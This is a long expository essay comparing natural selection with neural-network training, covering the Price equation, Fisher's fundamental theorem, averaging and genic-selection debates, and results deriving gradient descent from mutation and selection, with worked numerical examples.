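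When the Hessian has nonzero off-diagonal entries, Newton's step for one weight also depends on the slopes for other weights, so it uses the pairwise interactions that gradient descent leaves out of each step. But for a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, so engineers use approximations that need less computation.

Frank says that Newton's method and the equation for selection on correlated traits are mathematically analogous, because both multiply a slope by an inverse curvature. But Newton's method uses the curvature of the performance surface, while the selection equation uses the curvature of the distribution of variants, which is sharply curved where variation is small. If a population had little variation in a direction in which fitness is almost flat, it would move slowly where Newton's method would take a long step.

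Selection can bring a population's step closer to that of Newton's method. Grimmer notes that in a normally distributed asexual population without mutation, each generation of selection adds the negative Hessian of log fitness to the inverse of the covariance matrix. Suppose the variance starts at 1 in two directions whose curvatures are −10 and −1. After ten generations the variances are 1/101 and 1/11, a ratio of about 1 to 9, whereas Newton's method would scale the two directions in a ratio of 1 to 10. In this case Frank's analogy is more than notation. But both variances shrink every generation, so the population's step approaches the proportions of Newton's step but not its length.

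In Adam, f is the current gradient, and M is a diagonal matrix that rescales each weight's step, so it contains no interactions between weights. Frank points out that Adam's M reflects the size and noisiness of the gradients rather than curvature. Momentum is part of the bias term.

For ordinary momentum, Frank puts the running average of past gradients in γ and sets Cβ to zero. For Adam he does the reverse. Either works because, as he says, the parts of the bias lose their statistical meaning when there is only one list of weights. The same freedom lets him classify weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, as a bias too. So we can't learn much about how a component works from its position in the law.

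### From a single setting to a population

Frank orders learning methods by how much information they use beyond the current weights. Newton's method is at one end, because it takes both slopes and curvature from a single point. Natural selection and evolution strategies are at the other end, because they take both from a whole population. The natural gradient, developed by the statistician Shun-ichi Amari, is in between, because it takes slopes from one point but averages the curvature over a distribution of weight settings.

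Frank also places minibatch gradient descent in between, as a "quasi-population method". One of his reasons is that a batch samples many examples, but this has the weakness described in the last section, that the model runs every example at the same weights. His other reason is that a small batch gives an imprecise gradient. Where the true slope is weak, the imprecision dominates and the weights wander around the path that exact gradient descent would have taken. Over many steps they trace out a cloud of settings, which Frank treats as a population spread out in time. The effect is stronger with smaller batches.

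This does involve different settings of the other weights, so it comes closer to Fisher's average than the batch argument does. But the cloud forms only where the slope is weak compared with the noise. The optimiser also acts on each gradient immediately, rather than regressing performance on the weights after the cloud has formed, so each step still depends on the slope at one setting. The spread of the cloud depends on which examples have conflicting gradients, whereas the designer of an evolution strategy chooses the spread of the copies directly.

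Some methods run one learning process inside another. Model-agnostic meta-learning takes several gradient steps on a task, uses the result to improve the starting weights, and then discards the weights those steps produced. Frank compares this to animals whose learned skills affect their survival but do not pass to their offspring. The law covers such methods without changes when performance is measured after the inner learning.

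The look-ahead optimiser instead keeps part of what the inner process learned by moving its stored weights part of the way towards the inner result. Frank applies the Price equation twice to methods that pass on what the inner process learned. If the types are groups, each group's change in value is itself a change in an average, so it splits again into selection and transmission within the group. He says the look-ahead optimiser's move towards the inner result plays the role of selection and transmission between groups. The transmission is clear, but only one inner process runs at a time, so there are no competing groups for selection to act on.

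### Fisher's theorem and the chain rule

Frank's 2026 paper applies the same algebra to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Let pᵢ be the frequency of an allele and bᵢ its average effect on fitness, from the regression in the first section. The residuals of that regression average to zero, so mean fitness is the sum of bᵢpᵢ, with the regression's intercept counted as an effect whose frequency is always 1. The product rule gives

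Δw̄ = Σ bᵢΔpᵢ + Σ p′ᵢΔbᵢ

The sum of bᵢΔpᵢ is the change due to changing allele frequencies, with the average effects held at their old values. Fisher attributed this part to natural selection. The sum of p′ᵢΔbᵢ is the change due to shifts in the average effects, caused by a new environment or new combinations of genes.

If mean fitness starts at 1 and alleles pass to offspring without bias, Δpᵢ is the covariance of fitness with the count of allele i. Multiplying each covariance by bᵢ and summing gives the covariance of fitness with the part of fitness that the regression predicts. The residuals are uncorrelated with the predicted part, so the sum equals the variance of the predicted part, which is the additive variance in fitness. By Fisher's theorem, the part of the change in mean fitness due to selection equals this variance.

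In the two-locus population from the first section, with both alleles at 50%, A has an average effect of zero and B has one of −0.2. One generation of selection leaves A at 50% and lowers B to 45%, so the part of the change in mean fitness due to selection is −0.2 × −0.05, or 0.01, which equals the additive variance. The total change in mean fitness depends on how the organisms reproduce.

| Reproduction | Selection part | Changed average effects | Total change in mean fitness |
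|---|---|---|---|
| Genotypes pass whole to offspring | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Recombination reshuffles the alleles completely | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

When offspring inherit whole genotypes, the fittest combination, Ab, rises from 25% to 30% of the population. Recombination breaks up this excess of Ab, and the extra gain disappears. The allele frequencies are the same in both rows. Frank thinks Fisher tied natural selection to allele frequencies because recombination and mating rearrange alleles into new genotypes without changing how common each allele is.

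The selection part is a variance, so it can never be negative, but mean fitness can still fall. If a drought took 0.05 off every organism's fitness, the selection part would remain 0.01 while mean fitness dropped. Fisher opened his 1930 book with "Natural Selection is not Evolution", and in 1941 he complained that the geneticist Sewall Wright kept reading the theorem as a claim about the whole change in mean fitness. Frank compares Fisher's approach to isolating the force of gravity on a falling body that is also affected by friction. Price, in 1972, and the mathematician Warren Ewens, in 1989, worked out that Fisher meant only part of the change, but both objected to how he defined that part.

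Frank then compares gradient descent, which updates each weight by its partial derivative, to Fisher's isolation of changes in allele frequency while the average effects stay constant. He calls the two similar. In the two-weight model of the first section, the gradient was (−1, −0.5) and the update moved u by 0.1 and v by 0.05. If the slopes had stayed constant, the loss would have fallen by 0.125. It fell by about 0.113 because the slopes changed during the update.

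That difference only resembles Fisher's remainder. Mean fitness is exactly the sum of each allele's average effect times its frequency, but a loss is not generally the sum of each weight times its slope. In the two-weight model, that sum is −1 and the loss is 0.25. So the comparison holds for the part of the change calculated with the slopes held fixed, but the rest has no exact counterpart.

Frank's wider claim is that natural selection implicitly backpropagates reproductive success to the genes responsible. Here "chain rule" refers to two different operations. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives through every arithmetic step between a weight and the loss, so it requires access to all those steps. Natural selection doesn't trace the steps from a gene through an animal's development to its survival. Some organisms leave more offspring than others, and a biologist can recover the slopes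 afterwards by regression. Evolution strategies are closer to natural selection than backpropagation is, since they too need only a score for each copy.

Frank concedes that nonlinear interactions hinder this assignment of credit in both evolution and machine learning, but he says it typically works well enough to have produced living things and artificial intelligence. He bases this on the results and does not measure how often interactions mislead either process. He published the argument as an opinion article in *Evolution Letters*, without new data.

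Interactions also cause different problems in the two cases. A gradient correctly describes the current model, but its error grows as the step gets longer. An average effect may not describe any individual, as with allele A in the 50:50 population.

### What an identity can show

Frank describes the force-metric-bias law as a notational division of change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis". This is because the Price equation defines relative fitness as the new share divided by the old one, whatever caused the change, so no observation could contradict the equation. If a lottery had decided how many copies each of the three variants left, the covariance would still be 1/3 and the slope 0.5. Likewise, a training run that made a model steadily worse would fit the law, because the bias and noise terms can account for any change that the force and the metric leave over. Adam's fit to the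 law is therefore not evidence that Adam resembles evolution.

The identity is still useful because it shows that a slope and a variance are enough to calculate how selection moves a mean. It also lets results that depend only on the shared algebra carry over from one field to another. One example is the equality between regression slopes and averaged gradients in the last section, although it also required the weights to be normally distributed.

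Predicting more than one step also requires a rule for how the variance changes, which the formula for the mean does not include. When the three variants had fitnesses of 0.5, 2 and 0.5, the mean did not move, but the variance halved from 2/3 to 1/3. The same slope would then produce half as much response in the next generation.

Frank distinguishes two uses of the equation. The first is to calculate the fitnesses from the old and new shares, which can't go wrong. The second is to calculate the new shares from the old shares and a performance function. This can fail, because something other than performance may have driven the change. Claims about what training or selection will produce depend on the second use.

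The algebra also doesn't determine which part of a change deserves the credit. Economists use the same split to study wage gaps, in a method named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. Suppose one group averages 14 years of schooling and earns $2 an hour for each year, while another averages 12 years and earns $1.50 for each. The gap is $10 an hour, and the difference in schooling accounts for $4 of it at the first group's rate but $3 at the second group's. Economists often care most about the remainder, which may reflect discrimination, whereas Fisher treated his remainder as background. Frank says that causal meaning enters only when someone chooses what to hold fixed, and philosophers of biology dispute whether Fisher's choice identifies a real cause.

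Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, accepts Frank's argument from regression slopes to gradients and calls the unification "genuine and powerful", but objects that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative". One can use it to label each part of a given optimiser, but not to work out what kind of fitness, reproduction or mortality would make a population change as the optimiser does.

The noise term is Grimmer's main example. In evolution, random change arises because a finite number of organisms happen to survive and breed, and its size depends on the population. Frank adds ξ to complete the law and does not derive it from any such process. The Price equation is already exact without the noise term, since the realised shares include the effects of luck. A separate noise term makes sense only if the fitnesses are expected values, which require a model of how chance operates.

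Frank and Grimmer disagree about Adam. Frank can fit it into his law by assigning its momentum to the bias. Grimmer, who derives optimisers from a model of asexual lineages, holds that Adam in its usual form does not faithfully simulate evolution. In a biological population, bias comes from differences between parents and offspring. It could act like momentum only if offspring differed from their parents in the direction the population had recently been moving, and random mutation doesn't do this. Grimmer's altered version of Adam uses past gradients to increase the lineage's variance in the direction it has been moving, so that selection on the current gradient has more variation to act on in that direction.

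## The objection that averages record selection without explaining it

Frank holds that the algebra of average effects has causal meaning only once someone chooses what to hold fixed. Some critics think Fisher's choice leaves out the causes that matter. They accept the arithmetic of average effects but deny that it shows selection acting on single genes. Their main target is genic selectionism, the view that the single gene is the unit selection favours or eliminates. The biologists George Williams, in 1966, and Richard Dawkins, in 1976, made the best-known cases for it.

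### One allele in several genotypes

We can represent any evolution by natural selection by giving each allele a selection coefficient, a number for how far its fitness differs from that of its rivals. Genic selectionists concluded that the simplest view is that all selection is for or against single genes. In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin replied that this argument draws a claim about causes from a way of calculating. Answering a critic the next year in *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism*, they accused Williams and Dawkins of confusing "the computational adequacy of a mathematical model with a substantive causal theory".

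Critics argue that an allele's coefficient can be an artifact of averaging over genotypes in which the allele has different effects. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause a severe, often fatal disease.

The average can miss selection, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 80% of AA individuals, all Aa individuals and 60% of aa individuals survive to breed. With random mating, the allele frequencies stop changing when A reaches two-thirds. At that point, carrying A or a gives the same average chance of survival, about 87%, so A has an average effect of zero and the unchanging frequencies suggest that there is no selection. But about 13% of each generation still dies because of its genotype. These deaths remove A and a in proportion to their frequencies, so the frequencies stay the same.

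A defender of genic selection can reply that the partner allele is part of an allele's environment. On this account, A does well when its partner is a and badly when its partner is another A, just as a thick coat helps in winter and hinders in summer. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended averaging in 1988 by comparing evolutionary theory to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule. They also pointed out that reading depends on many genes, but a mutation at one locus can cause dyslexia. Because the usual allele at that locus makes a difference to reading, they were willing to call it a reading allele.

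That defence works when the question is whether an allele makes a difference in the usual circumstances. It works less well when circumstances vary within the population, because the average can then combine differences of opposite sign. At the made-up locus, replacing a with A raises survival by 40 percentage points when the other allele is a and lowers it by 20 when the other allele is A.

### Averaging across groups

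Winther, Wade and Dimond (2013), in *Pluralism in evolutionary controversies*, distinguish two disputed kinds of averaging. Horizontal averaging takes an allele's average effect across the other genes and the environments it occurs with. Vertical averaging combines selection at different levels, such as competition within groups and competition between them.

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson objected to the vertical kind in 1998. Their main concern was altruism, meaning behaviour that lowers an individual's own fitness and benefits its group. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 individuals, and each individual's fitness is 1 plus the fraction of altruists in its group, minus 0.2 if it is an altruist.

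| | Fitness of altruists | Fitness of the selfish | Altruists before | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20% | 17% |
| Second group | 1.6 | 1.8 | 80% | 78% |
| Both together | 1.48 | 1.32 | 50% | 53% |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the second group has more offspring and most of them are altruists. Someone who sees only the bottom row would conclude that altruism is the fitter trait. Sober and Wilson, quoted by Winther and colleagues, wrote that the averaging approach "fails to identify the separate causal processes" behind the outcome.

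In this case, though, a better regression separates the effects that the average combines. If we regress fitness on an individual's own type and its group's share of altruists, the slopes are −0.2 and +1. The advantage of 0.16 in the bottom row resembles an average excess, since it includes the benefit of being surrounded by other altruists. The average survival at the made-up locus is different because A's effect changes with its partner, so no single slope can describe it.

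The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2004 that the two objections conflict if we take them at face value. Suppose each copy of allele A adds 0.1 to fitness, so the three genotypes have fitnesses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The allele has the same effect in every genotype, so Sober and Lewontin would not object to averaging. But we can also treat each genotype as a group of two alleles. These groups differ in fitness, and the two alleles in a heterozygote usually have equal chances of reaching an offspring, so all the selection is between groups. By Sober and Wilson's standard, the allele's average fitness then hides the only selection taking place.

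So anyone who objects to averaging has to say which loss of information matters. Sober and Lewontin's standard is whether a gene's effect varies with context. This is the standard that applies to weights, because a weight's gradient also varies with the rest of the network.

### Fisher's population and Wright's

Disagreement over horizontal averaging goes back to Fisher and Sewall Wright. Fisher assumed a large, well-mixed population, in which each allele occurs in a broad sample of the available backgrounds. He wrote to Wright that the relevant size "must usually be the total population on the planet". Wright thought that much of evolution happened in small, partly isolated populations. In his shifting balance theory, chance changes gene frequencies in each local population, and selection then improves each population from its new starting point. The most successful populations send out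 more migrants, which spread their gene combinations.

In the two-locus example from the first section, A's average effect was +0.1 where B had a frequency of 25% and −0.1 where B had a frequency of 75%. If two isolated populations of equal size differ in this way and A starts at 50% in both, A spreads in the first and declines in the second. Among all the offspring pooled, A is still at exactly 50%. Its average effect across both populations is zero, which is correct for the pool but not for either population alone.

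Dawkins compared genes to rowers. A coach who wants the best crew tries the candidates in many random combinations and in all weathers, then picks those whose boats win most often. Critics answer that neither a coach nor natural selection has time to try every combination, so the only average is over the crews that actually raced. Lewontin wrote in 1974 that "context and interaction are of the essence". In 2000 Charles Goodnight and Michael Wade described an allele's additive effect as a statistical summary of many interactions rather than a fixed property of the gene.

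Winther and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, although Wade, one of the three, has long argued on Wright's side. How much the dispute matters depends partly on factors such as how divided real populations are and how often an allele's effect changes sign between them. But even in a perfectly mixed population, the question remains whether average effects are causes.

### Falconer's puzzle

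Fisher thought average effects were causal, since he pictured one as the result of experimentally changing one allele into another. Lee and Chow show why Falconer's version of that experiment did not match the regression.

Suppose a population contains 40 individuals with genotype A₁A₁, 40 with A₁A₂ and 20 with A₂A₂. Changing an A₁A₁ individual to A₁A₂ raises a trait by 3 units, and changing an A₁A₂ individual to A₂A₂ lowers it by 2.

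Falconer imagined picking a gene at random and changing it to A₂ if it is A₁. Of the 120 copies of A₁, 80 are in A₁A₁ individuals, where the change adds 3, and 40 are in heterozygotes, where it subtracts 2. The average is (80 × 3 − 40 × 2)/120, or 4/3.

The regression gives a different answer. If the genotypes have trait values of 0, 3 and 1, the covariance between the trait and the number of A₂ copies is 0.48, and the variance of the number of copies is 0.56, so the slope is 0.48/0.56, or 6/7.

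Lee and Chow trace the difference to a condition that Fisher attached to his experiment. He wanted the change in allele frequency to leave intact the rules by which alleles combine into genotypes. For one locus with two alleles, they express these rules as

λ = Q²/(PR)

where P and R are the frequencies of A₁A₁ and A₂A₂, and Q is half the frequency of the heterozygotes. Random mating makes λ equal to 1. In the example P is 0.4, and Q and R are both 0.2, so λ is 0.5.

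Random substitutions disturb λ. For example, four changes of the first kind and two of the second give genotype numbers of 36, 42 and 22 and raise λ to 0.56. One more change of the second kind brings it back to 0.51. In a very large population, λ stays constant if the two kinds of change occur in the ratio P(Q + R) to R(P + Q), which is 0.16 to 0.12, or 4 to 3. The average effect is then (4 × 3 − 3 × 2)/7, or 6/7, which equals the regression slope.

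This answers the suspicion that an average effect is only a correlation. If genotypes and environments are independent, the average effect is a weighted average of the changes that altering the genes would cause. Lee and Chow use the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a formal way to distinguish observing a value from setting it. For example, muddy ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground with a hose does not cause rain. In the same way, carrying the neutral allele M from the first section is evidence of higher fitness, but inserting M would not raise fitness.

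When genotypes and environments are not independent, the regression slopes include the benefit of better conditions. Lee and Chow therefore prefer Fisher's imagined experiment, which avoids the problem because the experimenter changes an allele and leaves the organism where it is.

Their solution depends on treating the rules of genotype formation as part of the environment. They admit that this may seem eccentric, because selection itself usually changes λ along with the allele frequencies. They reply that outside events, such as a new barrier to mating, can change λ too. They compare the situation to one of Fisher's experiments on sugar beet, in which fertiliser changes the weight of the roots, which in turn affects the purity of the sugar. An experimenter can reasonably ask how fertiliser would affect purity if root weight stayed the same, even though fertiliser always changes it.

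The solution is also weaker for several loci. With one locus, the right mixture of substitutions depends only on how common the genotypes are. With several, Lee and Chow could not find a mixture that reproduces the regression slopes without depending on the genotypes' trait values. A mixture that depends on the trait makes the average effect harder to think of as the result of one natural intervention. Interactions between loci are also what worry the critics most.

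Even in the simple case, the reply answers only part of the objection. The slope of 6/7 is an average of causal effects, but nobody in the population would change by 6/7. Sober and Lewontin could accept every step of the reply and still say that the causes are the +3 and the −2.

### Reading the Price equation causally

A similar question arises for the Price equation, which holds whatever caused the change. In 2020, Okasha and Jun Otsuka, a philosopher of biology, examined when we can interpret its terms causally, again using Pearl's methods. The selection term is a slope times a variance, so we can interpret it causally only if the slope gives the change in fitness that would follow from changing the trait directly. In the last section's example of three variants, the selection term was 1/3. It would still be 1/3 if a second, hidden trait had produced the differences in fitness, but raising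 a variant's value would then not increase its fitness.

The transmission term also has a causal reading in some cases. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, treats each mutation as a natural experiment. The mutated offspring is the treated subject, and its parent, which has the same genes apart from the mutation and lives in the same environment, is the control. Point mutations arise regardless of whether they help, which serves as the random assignment in a medical trial would. The difference in fitness between offspring and parent estimates the effect of the mutation.

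If fitness values stay constant from one generation to the next, the change in mean fitness is

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wτ)/w̄

Here τ is the average effect of the mutations that can arise from a given parental type, multiplied by how often they occur. The first term is due to selection and the second to mutation.

We can apply this to the four genotypes of the first section, whose fitnesses are 1.0 for ab, 1.2 for Ab, 1.0 for aB and 0.8 for AB. If they are equally common, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.02. Suppose 1% of offspring have their allele at the first locus switched. This raises fitness by 0.2 in the offspring of ab and AB parents and lowers it by 0.2 in the offspring of Ab and aB parents. The four effects average to zero, but the parents whose offspring lose fitness have more offspring, so the mutation term is −0.0002. Mean fitness therefore rises by 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.0198.

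Each mutation effect in this scheme belongs to one parental genotype. Switching a to A is one experiment in ab parents and another in aB parents, and their results, +0.2 and −0.2, stay separate until the last step. The averaging objection therefore has little force here. However, the selection term also concerns whole genotypes. It equals the full variance of 0.02, and the average effects of the single alleles account for only half of that. The scheme gives a causal account of selection among genotypes, as the critics of genic selection wanted, but it does not change the status of Fisher's average effects.

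Iacovacci limits the argument to haploid, asexual organisms in unchanging environments. He expects that it would need extending to cover recombination, gene interactions, and fitness that depends on the rest of the population. For instance, if a mutant reduced its parent's food supply, the parent would no longer be a fair control.

### The same objection applied to weights

Frank comes close to extending this dispute to neural networks. He defends Fisher's way of isolating each gene's effect partly by arguing that learning algorithms isolate parameters too, since the full calculation is rarely possible. He sees no way to resolve the disagreement between people who find this isolation misleading and people who find it useful, and he advises understanding both views. But he does not separate an average over genotypes from an average over training inputs, and the objection is not equally strong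 for both. One can argue that it extends to weights, but this is not an established position.

Evolution strategies are the closest match to Fisher's case, because they average over many settings of the other weights. They also meet the condition Iacovacci requires of mutations, since the program draws the noise without regard to whether it will help. In Lee and Chow's solution, the average effect is the change in the mean trait when allele frequency shifts and λ stays constant. Similarly, the regression slope across copies of a network is the change in mean performance when the average weights shift and the covariance matrix stays constant. For normally distributed noise this equality is exact however the weights interact, so the difficulty Lee and Chow met with several loci does not arise.

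Backpropagation avoids confounding because the loss is a known function of the weights, and each slope gives the effect of a small change to one weight with the others held fixed. It doesn't compare copies of a network, so correlations between weights don't distort the slopes. A weight that has no effect on the output has a slope of exactly zero, even if it rose and fell with a useful weight throughout training.

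Correlations in the data can still lead a model to learn the wrong feature. If every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, the gradient will push an image classifier towards detecting grass. The gradient is correct, because detecting grass does lower the loss on those photographs, but it is a mistake to assume that the training loss measures the ability to recognise cows.

The part of the objection that still holds concerns the average over inputs. Suppose the slope of the loss for some weight is −0.5 on each of four examples in one batch, and −3, −3, +2 and +2 on the four examples in another. Both batches average −0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises the weight by 0.05 in either case. This lowers the loss by about 0.025 on every example in the first batch, but in the second it lowers the loss by about 0.15 on two examples and raises it by about 0.1 on the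 other two.

There is a good case that the average explains the update in training, because the computer calculates the mean slope and moves the weight accordingly. Any other batch with the same mean would have moved the weight by the same amount. Natural selection involves no such calculation, so the mean causes the weight's movement more literally than an average effect causes a change in allele frequency.

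But the critic can use the same fact to restate the objection. If two very different batches produce the same update, we can't infer from the update's size what the weight does for the network. The change helps on every input in the first batch, but in the second it helps on some inputs at the expense of others, so the outcome depends on the mixture. If the examples with slopes of +2 became three times as common, the mean slope would be +0.75 and the weight would fall. This is a milder form of Falconer's puzzle, because an average of opposite effects depends on how they are weighted. The population's genotypes determine that weighting for an allele, and whoever assembled the training data determines it for a gradient.

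So the mean is enough to explain why the weight rose by 0.05, but we need the separate slopes to explain why the trained network does well on some inputs and badly on others. In the same way, we need the +3 and the −2 to explain what happens to particular individuals in Lee and Chow's population.

Some optimisers, such as Adam, also respond to more than the mean, because they divide each step by the typical size of the slope. If each set of four examples were repeated in its own long run, one example at a time, the typical size of the slope would be 0.5 in the first run and about 2.5 in the second. Adam's average step would be about a fifth as long in the second run, though the mean slope is the same. If the examples arrived in batches of four, Adam would receive only the mean of −0.5 each time and the two runs would be identical, so the batch size determines here whether disagreement between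 examples affects training.

An engineer can also recover what the average leaves out far more easily than a biologist can. Monnahan and Kelly had to breed monkeyflowers with each combination of alleles to find the effects that went into the averages. For a network, running backpropagation separately on each example gives every slope that was averaged into an update, provided someone saved the weights. Each slope is still measured at a single setting of the other weights, and its sign on the same example can change as training continues.

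## The case that a training run resembles asexual inheritance

Fisher had a biological reason to average an allele's effect over its partners. In a sexual population, recombination keeps giving an allele new partners, so in the long run it has to do well with common partners. A training run has no recombination. Each step starts from all the weights the previous step produced, so every weight keeps its partners. Bacteria reproduce similarly, by copying the whole genome. If bacteria are the better comparison, average effects may be a poor guide to how training changes a weight.

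### Why recombination makes averages matter

Suppose a haploid population has alleles A and A′ at one locus and B and b at another. A has a frequency of 10%, B has a frequency of 50%, and there is no linkage disequilibrium. The table gives the fitness of each genotype.

| | With B | With b | Average when B is at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A′ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

AB is by far the fittest genotype, but A does worse than A′ on average, because half of A's carriers have b. B also does slightly worse than b, because only 10% of B's carriers have A. B averages 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.04, while b averages 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.05.

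With free recombination, both A and B decline. A spreads only when B is above about 56%, and B only when A is above about 11%. Both start below those levels, so the decline of each makes conditions worse for the other, and A′b takes over. Without recombination, the four genotypes are separate clones, and AB has the most offspring.

| Generation | AB, no recombination | A′b, no recombination | AB, complete reshuffling | A′b, complete reshuffling |
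|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 47% | 38% | 2% | 54% |
| 20 | 92% | 7% | 0.3% | 72% |

The first round of selection changes the allele frequencies identically in both populations, and A falls from 10% to about 9.6%. But 70% of A's carriers now also have B, because the Ab individuals left few offspring. Without recombination, this association lasts into the next generation, so A's average fitness rises to 1.16 and A begins to spread. With recombination, the share of A's carriers that have B returns to about 50%, and A continues to decline.

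Selection on separate alleles misses most of the variance in fitness here. The total variance at the start is about 0.0185, but the additive variance is only 0.00025. One generation of selection raises mean fitness by about 0.018 without recombination, roughly seventy times the gain of about 0.00025 with complete reshuffling. Grimmer notes that the distinction between additive and total genetic variance disappears in an asexual population. Because the genome is inherited whole, selection can act on it as "a single, indivisible allele" and respond to any fitness difference between genomes, including one that comes entirely from an interaction.

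### A training run as a single lineage

The counterpart of AB in a neural network is a pair of weights that work well together and badly with other partners. Ordinary training does nothing to separate such a pair once it has formed, whereas sexual reproduction can separate A from B. A single AB individual entering a population of A′b has 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27, times the average number of offspring, but recombination leaves only half of its copies of A beside B. The number of AB individuals therefore tends to shrink by about 36% each generation, while in an asexual population it would grow by 27%.

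This is a good argument against treating a weight's gradient as an average effect. Under gradient descent, a weight only has to work with the values its partners pass through as training gradually changes them, never with unrelated values. Wright's small, isolated populations were partly a way to protect good combinations of genes from recombination, and a training run doesn't need this protection.

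However, a training run resembles an asexual population more in inheritance than in selection. The AB clone wins because 5% of the population already carries the combination, whereas a training run has only one set of weights, so there are no rival sets to select among.

To compare the two directly, we can turn the example into a network with two weights, x and y, that each lie between 0 and 1. Let its performance be

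1.1 − 0.5x − 0.1y + 0.9xy

This gives the four fitnesses when the weights are 0 or 1, with x = 1 standing for A and y = 1 for B. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, the slopes are −0.05 and −0.01, which equal the average effects of A and B in the population. Following the gradient therefore lowers both weights to zero, the equivalent of A′b. The training run ends where the sexual population did, even though it passes on its weights intact. If x and y both start at 0.6, the slopes are 0.04 and 0.44, and training reaches the equivalent of AB.

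Intact inheritance protects a combination that already exists, but it does not help gradient descent find one. Training many networks from different starting weights and keeping the best would be closer to selecting among clones.

Another difference makes training look more like sexual inheritance. In an asexual population, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine, so their lineages compete until one displaces the other, a process called clonal interference. Both mutations can spread only if one arises again in a lineage that already carries the other. Recombination can bring them together in a few generations. Gradient descent changes every weight in one step, so improvements to a billion weights all end up in the same network. It avoids clonal interference without breaking up combinations, as recombination can, although it computes each weight's gradient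 as if the other weights stayed fixed.

### Deriving gradient steps from mutation and selection

If training resembles an asexual lineage, mutation and selection alone should be able to produce something like gradient descent. Several results show that they can, under different assumptions.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, used a program that adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of a single network at each step. If the loss does not rise, the program keeps the new weights. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps them with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old ones. A larger β makes selection stricter. Physicists have long used the same acceptance rule to simulate particles.

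If the program kept every change, the average movement would be zero, because each change is as likely as its exact opposite. The rejections remove only changes that raise the loss, and they remove the more harmful ones more often. When the changes are small, a change ε raises the loss by about ε·∇U, and the program rejects it with probability βε·∇U. Averaging what remains gives a mean step of

−(βσ²/2)∇U

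This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In the two-weight model from the first section, where the gradient was (−1, −0.5), setting σ to 0.01 and β to 10 raises u by an average of 0.0005 per step and v by 0.00025. These average changes are in the right proportions, although the program never calculates a slope or compares different partners for u. But the random movement of each weight is about 0.01 per step, 20 times the average movement of u.

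If the program keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is. For a network with 7,489 weights, the typical random movement in one step is about 150 times as long as this average step.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the theory by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. They compared gradient descent with the average of many independent runs of mutation and selection from the same starting weights. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 runs followed gradient descent closely, though some of the largest weights differed. For a network with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced.

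The runs are averaged only for comparison. They did not exchange weights, and each followed the gradient, with noise, on its own. In one test with a finite β, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, and only their average matched it. With larger mutations the networks still learned but followed a different path, and with very large mutations they stopped learning.

Oly Sourbut published a more general proof on LessWrong, an online forum. The essay *Genes did misalignment first* cites it as a set of conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. In Sourbut's basic model, a parent has two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. The proof assumes that

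- the genome is a fixed number of continuous values, as a network's weights are;
- fitness depends only on the genome and does not change over time;
- mutations are equally likely in every direction and infinitesimally small;
- a larger fitness advantage never lowers the chance of being selected.

The proof does not depend on the particular rule Whitelam and colleagues use for keeping changes. For a tiny mutation, the change in fitness depends only on how far the mutation goes in the direction of the gradient. Two mutations that go equally far in that direction but have opposite sideways parts are equally likely to survive, so the sideways parts cancel on average, leaving a step along the gradient.

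### A version with recombination

Sourbut also sketched a version in which many mutations spread through a mixing population at once. Each mutation eventually either reaches every member or disappears, and the average result is again a step along the gradient. The size of the mutations explains the apparent contradiction with the AB example, where recombination completely changed the outcome.

Suppose one mutation changes the weights by δ and another by η. The benefit of δ in an individual that already has η is approximately

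δ·∇f + ½δᵀHδ + δᵀHη

where f is fitness and H is its Hessian. The last term is the interaction between the two mutations. If both mutations become ten times smaller, the first term becomes ten times smaller but the interaction becomes a hundred times smaller.

In the network with weights x and y, at x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, a mutation that raises x by 0.01 changes performance by −0.0005. If another mutation also raises y by 0.01, their interaction adds 0.00009, which is 18% of the first effect. If each mutation is 0.001 instead, the interaction is 1.8% of the first effect. As the mutations shrink toward zero, so does this percentage, and it no longer matters which individuals carry which mutations.

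Replacing A′ with A is a much larger change. It moves x from 0 to 1, which lowers fitness by 0.5 beside b and raises it by 0.4 beside B. The proof can include recombination only because its mutations are so small that combinations of them do not matter, so it does not show that recombination is harmless when genes have large effects. The proof also assumes that the population does not split into separate species and that fitness does not depend on which genotypes are common.

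A critic in the forum discussion objected to calling either result an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent, the minibatch method engineers use, partly because the noise differs. Suppose two weights have slopes that average zero over the training set but match in sign on each example. A minibatch will then move both up or both down, whereas symmetric mutations would move them in opposite directions as often as in the same direction.

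The critic also pointed out that the step length depends on the selection rule and the steepness of the slope, whereas plain gradient descent uses a fixed learning rate. The result is not very surprising, since the gradient is the only special direction that a method can detect in a tiny neighbourhood if it treats all directions alike. By that standard, nearly every method that works from local scores would count as gradient descent, although these methods differ in ways that matter a great deal in practice.

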